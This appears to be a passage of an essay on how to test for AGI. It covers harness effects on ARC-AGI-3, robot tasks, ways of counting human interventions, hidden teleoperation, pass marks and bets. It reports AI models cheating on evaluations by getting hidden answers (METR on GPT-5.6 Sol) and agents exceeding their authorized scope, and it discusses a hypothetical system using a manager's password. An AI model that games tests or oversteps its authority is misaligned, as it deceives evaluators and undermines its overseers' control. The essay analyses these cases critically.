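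Instructions can also give the system too much help. Boston Dynamics' engineers rewrote their tool descriptions until the Spot demonstration worked, and so passed on what they had learned from its failures. A simple rule would be to give the system whatever the manufacturer or employer already gives people, in the version that existed before the test.

Practice also needs a limit. Nine of Wang and colleagues' 35 groups of tasks allow between 3 and 50 resets, even under realistic conditions. A system that can start over 50 times may learn a movement it could never work out in one try. Whether 50 resets is too many depends on how many tries a person would get. A new clerk, for example, isn't expected to close the monthly accounts correctly without having seen it done.

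### How much time and money

A time limit is easy to state. Wang and colleagues also limited the number of tokens, but set the limit so high that no attempt reached it. This is a sensible way to prevent runaway spending without affecting the scores.

Setting a model's reasoning level in advance does not fix the cost of running it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model cost $26,098 to run at its highest reasoning setting and $49,791 with reasoning turned off. Both runs used the common harness that ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, uses for every model. The cost was probably lower with reasoning because the model wasted fewer moves. By comparison, ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

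Whether a high cost should count as failure depends on what the test is for. An employer won't pay $300,000 a year for a clerk. But someone who wants to know whether a machine has general intelligence shouldn't care much about the cost, since the same machine may cost a tenth as much two years later.

### The same model with a different memory

The interface through which a system sees and acts can matter more than any of these choices. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and using fewer actions earns a higher score.

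ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long history with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room.

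| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning setting than it did at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also admitted that it had spread a misleading comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and the 7.8 percent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7 percent. Astra was still far better, but part of the apparent improvement came from the change of harness.

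OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Sol still had a record of its past moves and some brief notes, but the harness dropped the oldest part once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI benefits from this explanation, but ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind with Astra in its own tests, which makes the explanation much more credible.

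ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and that a common harness gives the fairest comparison between companies. This condition is demanding, like playing chess but forgetting after each move everything you had thought about the position, except for a few lines you had written down. A strong player might still win, but the result would depend a good deal on their note-taking.

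For a test of AGI, it seems better to let developers supply their own harness, provided they fix it beforehand and use it for every task. The two features that helped Astra contain no information about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. A system deserves credit for a maze-solving program if it writes the program during the test, but not if engineers wrote it for the test and put it in the harness. Astra wrote its own programs in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code. For one maze-like game with guards, it wrote a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols.

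### Better controls for the same robot

Changing the interface can have a similar effect on a physical task. Robocurve, a two-person public benefit corporation according to Y Combinator's *Robocurve*, tests AI models on real robots. In one of its experiments, GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright with robot arms. The researchers then gave Astra new control tools, made with OpenAI's programming agent Codex, that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another model response after each one.

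Laurente-Ticong reported the results:

| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median completion time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average AI cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

The model and its allowance of calls stayed the same. If the new controls had made no difference, a split as uneven as 5 and 10 successes would occur about 3 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But ten attempts can't show that the new setup is perfectly reliable. Including the cost of failed attempts, each success with the original controls cost about $329, or 26 times as much as with the new ones.

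In the first column, Astra seems to have spent much of its allowance on small movements, but a tester who saw only that column might have concluded that it was bad at handling bottles. The new tools were part of the experiment's design, so the second column measures Astra with help from whoever decided what to build. The improvement would have been Astra's own achievement if it had built the tools itself as part of the task.

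### How large the building blocks are

In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of help directly by having 12 models write programs for simulated robot arms and varying the commands the programs could use. At the highest level, one command might locate and grasp a cube. At the lowest, a model had to combine separate commands to find the cube in the camera image, work out its position, and calculate the joint angles that would bring the gripper there.

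Average success rose with each step toward larger commands, as one would expect, since these contain solutions that people have already worked out. When the models had only the small commands, they also wrote more programs that crashed, but Fu and colleagues found that this explained only part of the difference in success.

Feedback made up for much of the missing help. When models could run a program, see what happened and write another, those with low-level commands sometimes did as well as those with high-level ones. Models did worse with raw camera images added than with text alone, but better when a second model described in words what had changed. *Robotics Harness Optimization*, which presents a rival method, reports that the best CaP-X agent drops from 68.29 percent to 24 percent without repeated attempts to correct its program.

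Fu and colleagues recommend judging general systems mainly on the low-level commands, so that a high score reflects the system's reasoning and not a convenient set of tools. That rule suits their question, but the manufacturer's own commands are a more natural limit for the robot-dog test. The system could use "walk forward" because it comes with the robot, but not "find the glove."

The effect of the harness isn't always as large as on ARC-AGI-3. Wang and colleagues found that switching harnesses changed a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points, which could still be enough to move a system across a pass mark.

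### A weak mind or a weak body

A human baseline helps show why a system failed. If people succeed with the same equipment, as Butter-Bench's human operators usually did, the problem is probably the system. If they also fail, the problem may be the gripper, the camera or the task.

The comparison works best if people do the task twice, once through the system's interface and once with the ordinary controller. Suppose they complete 90 percent of errands with the controller, but only 60 percent when typing commands and looking at still pictures. If the system completes 30 percent through that same interface, roughly half of its 60-point deficit comes from the interface and half from the system. The split is rough because an interface that is awkward for people may suit a machine. For example, few people could steer a robot by typing coordinates, but a language model might do this more easily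 than use a joystick.

The organizers must also decide which people to use for comparison and how much practice they get. Fu and colleagues' experts reached an average of 88.5 percent, and no model equaled them on its first program with low-level commands. But the experts were seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, and they could keep debugging until their programs worked, while the models had one try. Fu and colleagues reasonably describe the human result as close to an upper limit, so it is a poor standard for ordinary human ability.

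ARC Prize instead tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level. Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels when it used the Provider Adapter harness. Leaving out people who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay records that the average human tester would score only 48 percent, even though people have solved every game. So "human level" on this benchmark could mean 48 percent or 100 percent, depending on whether it refers to the average tester or to what people can do collectively.

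### Two attempts to specify open-endedness

ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life, and doesn't claim that Astra's result proves AGI. A game can be new to the player and still be closed in this sense. A clerk's job is open partly because nobody has listed everything the clerk may need to do, which makes it hard to write a test that two laboratories could run the same way.

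The Tong test, which Peng and colleagues published online in 2023, specifies the kind of environment in which a system is tested. Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* describes a platform that combines infrastructure and evaluation tools with changing physical and social situations in which an embodied system has to act. These situations are closer to life than a list of questions, but someone still has to decide which ones appear and how much comforting a child should count compared with carrying a chair.

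Ben Goertzel, who helped develop the coffee test, thought the Tong test looked fairly reasonable, but that it tested for "human-capable AGI" and not AGI in general. He also doubted that any single test would be enough, because different systems will do well on different dimensions. He would use such test environments to study systems rather than to measure them. His objection seems right if the organizers want one number for general intelligence, but it matters less if they only want to know whether a system can do the things in the test.

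Xu and Ren's more radical proposal, the Artificial Open World, would have a computer generate worlds so unlike ours that the developers' experience would be useless. A world would start with two kinds of basic entities, which push or pull one another according to randomly generated equations. Groups of them would combine into larger things with their own ways of interacting. The small-scale laws would stay fixed while the large-scale ones kept changing, much as physics stays the same while the weather changes. Developers could inspect a world after the test, because the next system would face a different one.

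A problem in such a world is a pair of states, (*s*, *s*′), where *s* is how things are and *s*′ is how they should be. The agent has to find actions that turn *s* into *s*′. It scores more if it needs fewer observations and less time, and the score can be adjusted for the memory and computing power it uses. The testers then track how quickly the agent earns points. Xu and Ren want to measure how fast this rate rises in a new world, how high it gets, and how far it falls when the laws change. The rate should fall only a little for an agent that generalizes well.

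Xu and Ren left the formal details and the software for later. They had not decided how to combine the three measurements into one score, how to compare memory and computation across different designs, or how to allow for target states that would occur even if the agent did nothing. They also assumed that an agent that adapts to these worlds would adapt to ours, because these worlds and ours develop in a similar way, but nobody can check this assumption until the worlds are built.

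The Artificial Open World has two further difficulties. People might do very badly in a world where nothing they know applies, so comparing a system with them there would reveal little about whether it was as capable as they are in ordinary life. The agent is also always given a target state, whereas a good employee sometimes notices that the target is wrong or that nobody has set one. The Artificial Open World can supply endless new problems, but it leaves out this part of open-endedness.

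### An illustrative specification

The two lists below illustrate how an organizer might settle these choices. The numbers in them are judgments that no trial has tested.

For the robot-dog test:

- Robot: one of three commercial robot dogs with gripper arms, which the organizers choose by lot on the day. It keeps the manufacturer's walking software.
- Task source: 30 errands drawn from several hundred that people working in three office buildings wrote down. Human operators must have completed each errand with the same robot. The organizers publish the list after the test.
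- Preparation: the manufacturer's manual and two hours of practice in a fourth building, for the system and the human operators alike.
- Tools: the robot's sensors and standard commands, a computer for writing and running programs, and a harness that the developer submits a month earlier.
- Budget: one hour and $200 in computing charges per errand.
- Stopping rule: an errand ends when the system reports that it has finished, exceeds the budget, or creates a danger. The test ends after all 30 errands, however well or badly the system is doing.

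For the year-long-job test:

- Job: accounts clerk at a firm with no financial interest in the developer. A person must have held the job for the previous two years.
- Task source: whatever work arrives, under the job description written for that person.
- Preparation: the firm's normal induction, with the same documents and the same colleague to answer questions.
- Tools: the software, permissions and telephone that the previous clerk had. The developer fixes the model and harness on the first day.
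- Budget: no more than the full cost of employing a clerk, with no more of the manager's time than a new clerk would receive.
- Stopping rule: the test ends after twelve months, or on the day the firm would have dismissed a human clerk under its usual policy. If the firm closes or abolishes the job for unrelated reasons, the result is void.

A roboticist might object to choosing the robot at random, since a laboratory repeating the test would have to buy three. François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, would probably want a record of everything the system had practiced before the month began. Someone interested in abilities beyond those of humans might keep errands that human operators couldn't complete, although failing them would be hard to interpret.

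An employer could also reasonably object that barring upgrades to the model makes the job test unlike any real use of AI. The cost limit may be too strict for a researcher but too loose for an employer, who would have little reason to replace a clerk with a system that cost the same. One accounts office is also a small sample of working life. An organizer with more money could place copies of the system in ten firms, or choose the occupation at random after the developer had submitted the harness. The random choice would probably do more to exclude a program that can only process invoices.

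## How can one tell that the system did the work itself?

A human clerk asks questions, and a manager corrects the clerk's mistakes, so it would be unfair to fail an AI system for getting any help. A reasonable definition is that a system works independently if it gets no more help than a competent person in the same job would. An accounts clerk, for example, might ask several questions a day and need a second signature for large payments. The robot-dog test allows almost no help, because the human operators in the comparison fetch the glove without any.

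People can help a system in at least six ways:

| Kind of help | Example | When it counts against the system |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Creating an email account or charging the robot | When a new employee or operator would get less |
| Approval | Signing off a large payment | When a clerk could have made the payment alone, or when the approver keeps catching mistakes |
| Hint | Reminding a shop manager that an attendance policy exists | When a competent person would not have needed it |
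| Rescue after failure | Lifting the robot out from behind a chair | Almost always |
| Hidden teleoperation | Steering the robot from another room | Always, and it makes the result void |
| Checking of output | Rereading every invoice before it goes out | When people check a clerk's work less |

A person who must approve a system's commands, as the researcher did in Project Fetch, does part of the thinking if they refuse one bad command in ten, so testers should record refusals as well as approvals. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests dividing the number of mandatory human approvals by the number of consequential decisions. If a system working as a clerk makes 200 such decisions a month and a manager must approve five, the rate is 2.5 percent. Testers would then compare this with the rate for a human clerk in the same firm.

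Some competitions deduct points for help instead of forbidding it. In RoboCup@Home's *Forms & Score Sheets* (2024), a household robot earns 400 points for carrying out a command in the general-purpose test. It loses 50 if the team supplies its own operator and another 50 if someone bypasses its speech recognition. The deduction for telling a person to do part of the task can reach 400 points. Deducting points works well for ranking robots, but in a pass-or-fail test it would let a system that needed help several times make up for it by doing well elsewhere.

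### Three measures of help

An intervention is any human act during a test that corrects, unblocks or redirects the system. Suppose that a system works for *T* hours and people intervene *K* times. They spend *S* hours in total on helping, watching and checking, and the employer accepts *A* hours' worth of work. Three measures follow:

- interventions per working hour = *K* / *T*
- mean time between interventions = *T* / *K*
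- supervisor hours per hour of accepted work = *S* / *A*

The first two contain the same information, but the second is easier to read when interventions are rare. For the third, *A* should be the time a competent person would have needed for the accepted work. Otherwise a system could improve its score by working slowly.

The table applies the measures to an invented week in an accounts office. A colleague checks everything system A does, while system B asks many short questions but needs little checking.

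| | System A | System B | Human clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours (*T*) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Interventions (*K*) | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Supervisor hours (*S*) | 18 | 2 | 3 |
| Accepted work in hours (*A*) | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Interventions per working hour | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mean time between interventions | 20 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Supervisor hours per hour of accepted work | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

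System A needs a tenth as many interventions as system B, but it takes up nine times as much of other people's time. System B interrupts its colleagues twice as often as the human clerk does, but takes up less of their time overall. Most managers would probably prefer system B, so supervisor hours seem the best single measure for the job test. They can still understate how much help a system received, because a manager who stops a payment to a fraudster in one minute has contributed much more than a minute of work. Testers should therefore also record what each intervention prevented.

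### Counting interventions in real trials

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case in which the measures give different results. Four-legged robots mapped and measured trees in forests in three European countries. They walked by themselves for over 90 percent of the mission time. But in 16 missions totaling about 2.8 hours, people took control 67 times, or about once every two and a half minutes. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds. A safety operator followed the robot throughout with a remote control while a second person supervised the mission, so an hour of robot work took about two hours of human attention. Some of that attention was only a precaution, and three missions needed no intervention.

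The mean time between interventions has more than one definition. The first Finnish mission lasted 576 seconds and had two interventions, so dividing the duration *T* by the number of interventions *K* gives 288 seconds. Mattamala and colleagues instead averaged the lengths of the three stretches in which the robot walked by itself, which gives 176 seconds. Their formula also works for a mission without interventions, where *T* / *K* would divide by zero.

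The count also depends on the supervisor, because the same robot can look more independent when its supervisor waits longer before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping. One participant with intermediate experience gave a stuck robot 10 to 20 seconds to free itself.

A fixed rule for counting interventions reduces this problem. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) records an intervention whenever a robot exceeds the time limit for a task or an operator has to abort the run. In the company's one-hour trial of a humanoid doing logistics work, the robot completed 124 tasks with an average of 137 seconds between interventions. That means about 26 interventions, or roughly one for every five completed tasks. The company also reports tasks per hour, which is sensible because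 a robot that hardly moves may need few interventions.

A low number of human takeovers can be misleading, because one long takeover can cover several problems that would otherwise each have needed their own. *AURA* (2026) describes a system for navigating cities that shares control with a person. In its simulated tests, the number of takeovers fell when each one lasted longer, but the person spent more time in control. *I3L* (2026), which covers robots that move around and handle objects, avoids this confusion by separately reporting the number of takeovers, their duration and the share of time under human control.

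A low number of interventions isn't always a good sign, because a system that never asks for help may be guessing. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) counts a robot's own requests for help as interventions and recommends reporting the intervention rate next to the success rate. If a clerk asks about a doubtful invoice and then handles it correctly, the question was part of doing the job well.

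Systems can already run with very little help when the job is narrow. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a setup that tests robot control policies around the clock. People intervened three times in 24 hours, mostly to put objects or the robot arm back in place, which took an estimated three minutes. Running the same number of trials by hand would have taken a person about 16 hours. But the setup repeats a few fixed tasks in the same scenes, so it reveals little about general intelligence. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang and Messina, 2007) treats independence from people as only one of three aspects of autonomy, along with the difficulty of the mission and of the surroundings.

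### OpenAI's research agents

The best recent figures on human help with office work come from OpenAI. It reported on September 6, 2026, that over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. If that share still held in October, when agents succeeded at 35 percent of such tasks, fewer than 18 percent of attempts would have succeeded without human intervention.

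The same company's agents look far more independent when measured by hours worked. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about three quarters of all hours worked. But a night an agent spends on a useless experiment adds as many hours to that total as a night spent solving the problem.

An intervention in OpenAI's figure might be a one-line answer or a complete change of plan. The figure shows that people were still steering the agents, but there is no human baseline to compare it with. A new engineer given a day's work would probably ask a question or two as well, so the figure can't show that the agents needed more help than a new colleague would.

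### Robots with hidden operators

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot from a distance. At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids served drinks and posed for photos. *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (The Star, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that employees elsewhere oversaw many of the conversations and games, though the robots used AI to walk. In the following days, Optimus engineer Milan Kovac acknowledged that the robots "were human assisted to some extent," according to *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (Axios, 2024).

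Tesla had not advertised that its robots were remotely controlled (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*), but at least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Guests who didn't ask could easily have thought the robots were autonomous.

Once people know that a company has used hidden operators, they may doubt its other demonstrations. In December 2025, one of Tesla's Optimus robots was handing out water in Miami when it raised both hands toward its head and fell over backward. Some viewers thought an operator had just taken off a headset. Nobody outside Tesla seems to know what happened. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said that AI alone controlled the robot in other demonstrations, including one of martial arts, but viewers cannot check this from the videos.

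Other companies' demonstrations are often just as unclear. People with controllers ran nearly all the popular humanoid boxing and dancing shows at IFA, a consumer electronics fair, according to Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026). Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in October and found that five did not state whether the robot was acting by itself. The three that claimed autonomy were all from the company Figure. The founder of Qualia, a robotics software company, admitted that the humanoid washing dishes in its promotional video wasn't real, according to Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake*.

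### Why fooling a judge proves little

*React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025) proposes a test in which a judge interacts nonverbally with a robot or animated character for one minute, then decides whether it is autonomous or operated by a person. An AI passes if most judges believe a person is operating it.

Passing the test shows that the AI's reactions look human, but not that the AI is autonomous, because a character with a hidden human operator should pass even more easily. The test makes sense only if the organizers already know who is in control.

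The first trial suggests that judges are unreliable. Twenty adults each met six characters on a screen, including a penguin, a banana and a toilet. A person operated every character through face and body tracking, but the researchers told participants that all six were autonomous. Afterward, eight participants suspected that a person had operated at least one character, while nine thought all six were autonomous.

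Their reasons had more to do with how a character looked than with how it was controlled. Participants suspected the human-looking character most, and nobody suspected the banana or the toilet. One participant thought the robot character reacted too poorly to have an operator. Quick reactions made some participants suspect a person, but one took them as a sign of software. The participants would probably have been more suspicious if the researchers hadn't misled them, and the trial included no autonomous characters for comparison. The trial still shows how easily people can miss an operator when they can judge only by behavior.

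The organizers of a robot-dog test need to know where the commands come from. They could record every command and match it to an output of the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a person there could be sending the commands instead, so an independent firm should host the model or monitor the developer's servers. The organizers could also start 30 copies on 30 errands at the same moment, without warning. To cheat, the developer would then need about 30 hidden operators ready to work.

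### When the system cheats

Even when nobody helps it, a system can get credit for work it did not do. METR (2026) found this in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In some runs, Sol obtained hidden material about the tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem.

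Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those runs:

| Scoring rule for runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thought Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of results on other benchmarks that OpenAI had shared.

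Counting the cheating runs as failures may underestimate what Sol could do, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting them as successes gives it credit for cheating. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. One remedy would be to fix the fault that allowed the cheating, state the rule against it more clearly and run the task again, although this takes time and the model may find another fault.

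Deciding how to treat cheating is simpler in the year-long-job test. If a clerk makes the accounts balance by inventing an entry, the accounts are still wrong and somebody else has to redo them. An employer would count this as a failure and would also have reason to check the clerk's other work. Cheating therefore increases supervisor hours even after the original mistake has been corrected.

### Staying within authority

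It is less obvious how to judge a system that completes the work properly but exceeds its authority. Suppose a supplier threatens to stop deliveries while the manager is away, and the system uses the manager's password to approve a payment the firm owes. The deliveries continue. The question matters in practice because Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their agents got into outside systems without permission, and OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

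The argument against failing the system for breaking rules is that obedience and intelligence are different things. A brilliant person may ignore every rule in the building. Good employees also bend rules, and workers sometimes put pressure on an employer without striking by following every rule to the letter, which slows the work badly. A test that punished every small departure from procedure would favor systems that stop whenever the manual is unclear.

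These points are a good reason not to treat such an act as evidence of low intelligence, but they don't show that the system did the job. A firm hires a clerk to pay suppliers within limits that protect it from fraud and from errors the clerk can't see. For example, the manager may have delayed the payment because of a dispute. After an incident like this, the firm also can't leave the clerk alone with its bank account, so the clerk needs more supervision than usual. A system that exceeds its authority should therefore count as having failed at the job whenever a human employee would be fired for doing the same.

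The firm's existing disciplinary policy can settle how serious a breach must be for the system to lose the job. A clerk who orders paper from the wrong budget gets a reminder, and so should the system. A system that makes a payment with somebody else's password, or hides what it did, would face dismissal in many offices even if the payment was correct. The testers should check that the system had the same written limits as its predecessor, because a person may know from years of office work that borrowing a password is forbidden even if nobody has said so. They could also report the quality of the work separately from whether the system kept the job.

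The same rule can apply to the robot dog. If the glove is behind a locked door, the system may look for another way in or ask at reception for permission to enter, as a human operator would. If it breaks the lock, it fails the errand, even if it brings back the glove.

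## Where should the pass mark be set, and who decides?

Once testers agree that a system did its own work, they have to decide whether the work was good enough. Setting a pass mark means choosing which human is the standard, what share of jobs or tasks the system must manage, how reliably it must manage them, and at what cost and speed. Two people can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI because they set one of these differently.

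### One system, sixteen pass marks

Suppose everyone knows exactly what an AI system can do. As an accounts clerk, it does better work than 60 percent of human clerks. It can do 55 percent of desk jobs about as well, and in any one of those jobs it has an 85 percent chance of lasting a year. It costs 20 percent more than a clerk but closes the monthly accounts in half the time.

| Threshold | The system passes at | The system fails at |
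|---|---|---|
| Which human | The average clerk | A clerk who is better than nine in ten others |
| Share of jobs | More than half of desk jobs | Nine in ten desk jobs |
| Reliability | An 80% chance of lasting the year | A 90% chance |
| Cost and speed | Cheaper or faster than a clerk | No more expensive than a clerk |

Choosing one of the two settings for each threshold gives 16 possible pass marks, and the system meets only one of them.

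People who bet on AGI have had to argue about these choices because their bets must eventually be settled. In a comment under Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?*, a question on which people bet play money, one trader took AGI to mean at least human level in everything, but found it unclear whether that meant the average human or the best. "Average" could also mean the average adult or the average worker in a given job. The average adult has never closed a set of accounts, so beating the average adult at bookkeeping is much easier than beating the average clerk. The year-long-job test avoids the extremes by setting the standard at a competent employee, someone the firm would want to keep.

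Nilsson measured progress by the share of jobs that machines could do, and OpenAI's charter requires "most" economically valuable work. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* mentioned 50, 90 and 99 percent of remote jobs as possible thresholds. Counting tasks instead of jobs can change the result. If every job consisted of 20 kinds of task and a system could do all but one kind in each, it could do 95 percent of the tasks but hold none of the jobs.

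The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons for the same model shows that the required reliability matters as much. Cost and speed are harder to settle because a system can be better than a person on one and worse on the other. The creator of another Manifold market ruled out any system that is both slower and more expensive than a person. A system that is worse on only one of the two could count if it commonly made sense to use it instead of hiring someone. Under that rule, whether the imagined clerk passed would depend on local wages, so the same software might count as AGI in Zurich, where wages are high, but not in Manila, where they are lower.

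### What ten passes show

Testers have to estimate a system's reliability from trials. If a system has the same chance *p* of passing each year-long trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* in a row is *p*^*n*. A system with a pass rate of 74 percent would pass ten in a row about 5 percent of the time. After ten passes in ten trials, testers can therefore conclude, at 95 percent confidence, only that the pass rate is above 74 percent. In general, the lower bound at that confidence after *n* passes without a failure is 0.05^(1/*n*).

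| Pass rate to show | Trials needed if the system passes them all |
|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 |
| Above 80% | 14 |
| Above 90% | 29 |
| Above 95% | 59 |
| Above 99% | 299 |

Showing a 90 percent pass rate takes 29 worker-years. Testers could finish in one calendar year by running 29 copies at once, but copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If all 29 copies work at firms that use the same accounting program, testers will learn little about how the model would do at offices that use a different one.

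Requiring a perfect record would also fail most good systems. A system with a true pass rate of 95 percent would pass 29 trials in a row only 23 percent of the time. Testers could instead allow two failures in 61 trials, which gives the same confidence that the true rate is above 90 percent. The 95 percent system would then pass the test 41 percent of the time, but the trials would take twice as many worker-years. Testers must choose the number of trials beforehand so that they can't keep going until the record happens to look good.

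It takes fewer trials to show that a system falls short of the pass mark than to show that it meets it. A system with a 90 percent pass rate would fail four or more trials in ten only about 1 percent of the time, so that many failures would be strong evidence that its pass rate is lower.

The robot-dog test is much easier to repeat enough times to estimate a success rate. A robot can attempt 30 errands in a few days, and completing all 30 would show a success rate above 90 percent. Completing 27 would show only that the rate is above 76 percent.

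### How many people last a year?

Many human employees don't last a year either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has followed a sample of Americans born from 1957 to 1964, and about a third of the jobs they started around age 40 ended within a year. At that rate, the chance that 29 new hires would all still be in their jobs after a year is about 8 in a million.

The figure includes people who quit for something better and people whose temporary jobs ended, so the share whom employers dismissed must be smaller. Dismissals are the fairer comparison, because an AI system won't quit for personal reasons. But if a firm dismisses one new clerk in ten for poor work, all the clerks in a group of 29 would keep their jobs only about 5 percent of the time. Requiring 29 passes in a row is therefore a good way to show that a system is more reliable than these clerks, but a system that is equally reliable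 would usually fail.

Comparing the system directly with human clerks would take even more trials. If the system lasted the year 80 percent of the time and clerks did so 90 percent of the time, testers would need about 200 of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Nobody is likely to pay for that soon. The first year-long results will probably come from a handful of offices, and the testers should report how little those results prove. One pass shows a rate above 5 percent, and three passes show a rate above 37 percent.

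### The model car

Metaculus, a forecasting site, has a question about when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the terms, a single system must meet four conditions:

- It passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can exchange text, images and audio with it.
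- It assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- It averages at least 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject.
- It solves at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with its first answer.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, name the parts and report its progress while building the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of four specialized programs.

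The model car makes this the public commitment closest to the robot-dog test, but it is easier because the terms don't forbid training the system on that exact kit and require only one successful demonstration. A single success is reasonable evidence that a system can build the car, but almost no evidence of how often it would succeed.

The question was still open in late October 2026. About 1,900 forecasters gave a median date of November 2030. Greg Brockman had said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but this didn't settle the question, presumably because nobody claimed that GPT-6 Astra met all four conditions.

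Metaculus forecasters expect "weakly general" AI in September 2027, and a smaller group expects superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI. Combining the two medians puts superintelligence in early 2030, before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from different groups can't be combined exactly, but forecasters may think that the conditions for general AI, such as assembling a model car, are a poor guide to when AI becomes very powerful. A tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, reflects the opposite worry, that a rigid system unable to develop new abilities could meet the conditions.

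### Two bets

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, sets out a bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even.

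Both men agreed that doing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. To reach eight, an AI would have to do at least two of the four hardest, which include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries.

The tasks should not need ten completely separate systems, though developers may adapt a system to each task within reason, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges may also count a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it, for example because it has no commercial value. This keeps a task from counting as a failure only because nobody was interested in trying it, but it requires the judges to predict a result instead of observing one.

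One task in the bet, which has a year left, is to convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, a footnote narrowed the task to 20 papers that mostly rely on mathematics already in formal libraries, and required success on all 20. By the earlier calculation, 20 successes in a row would show a success rate above 86 percent.

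In 2022 two AI forecasters, Barnett and Besiroglu, offered an even-odds bet that at most one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026 (*A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*). The events included high scores on several benchmarks, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very expensive training run, and a robot that could load an ordinary dishwasher, unload it and stack the dishes in a cabinet.

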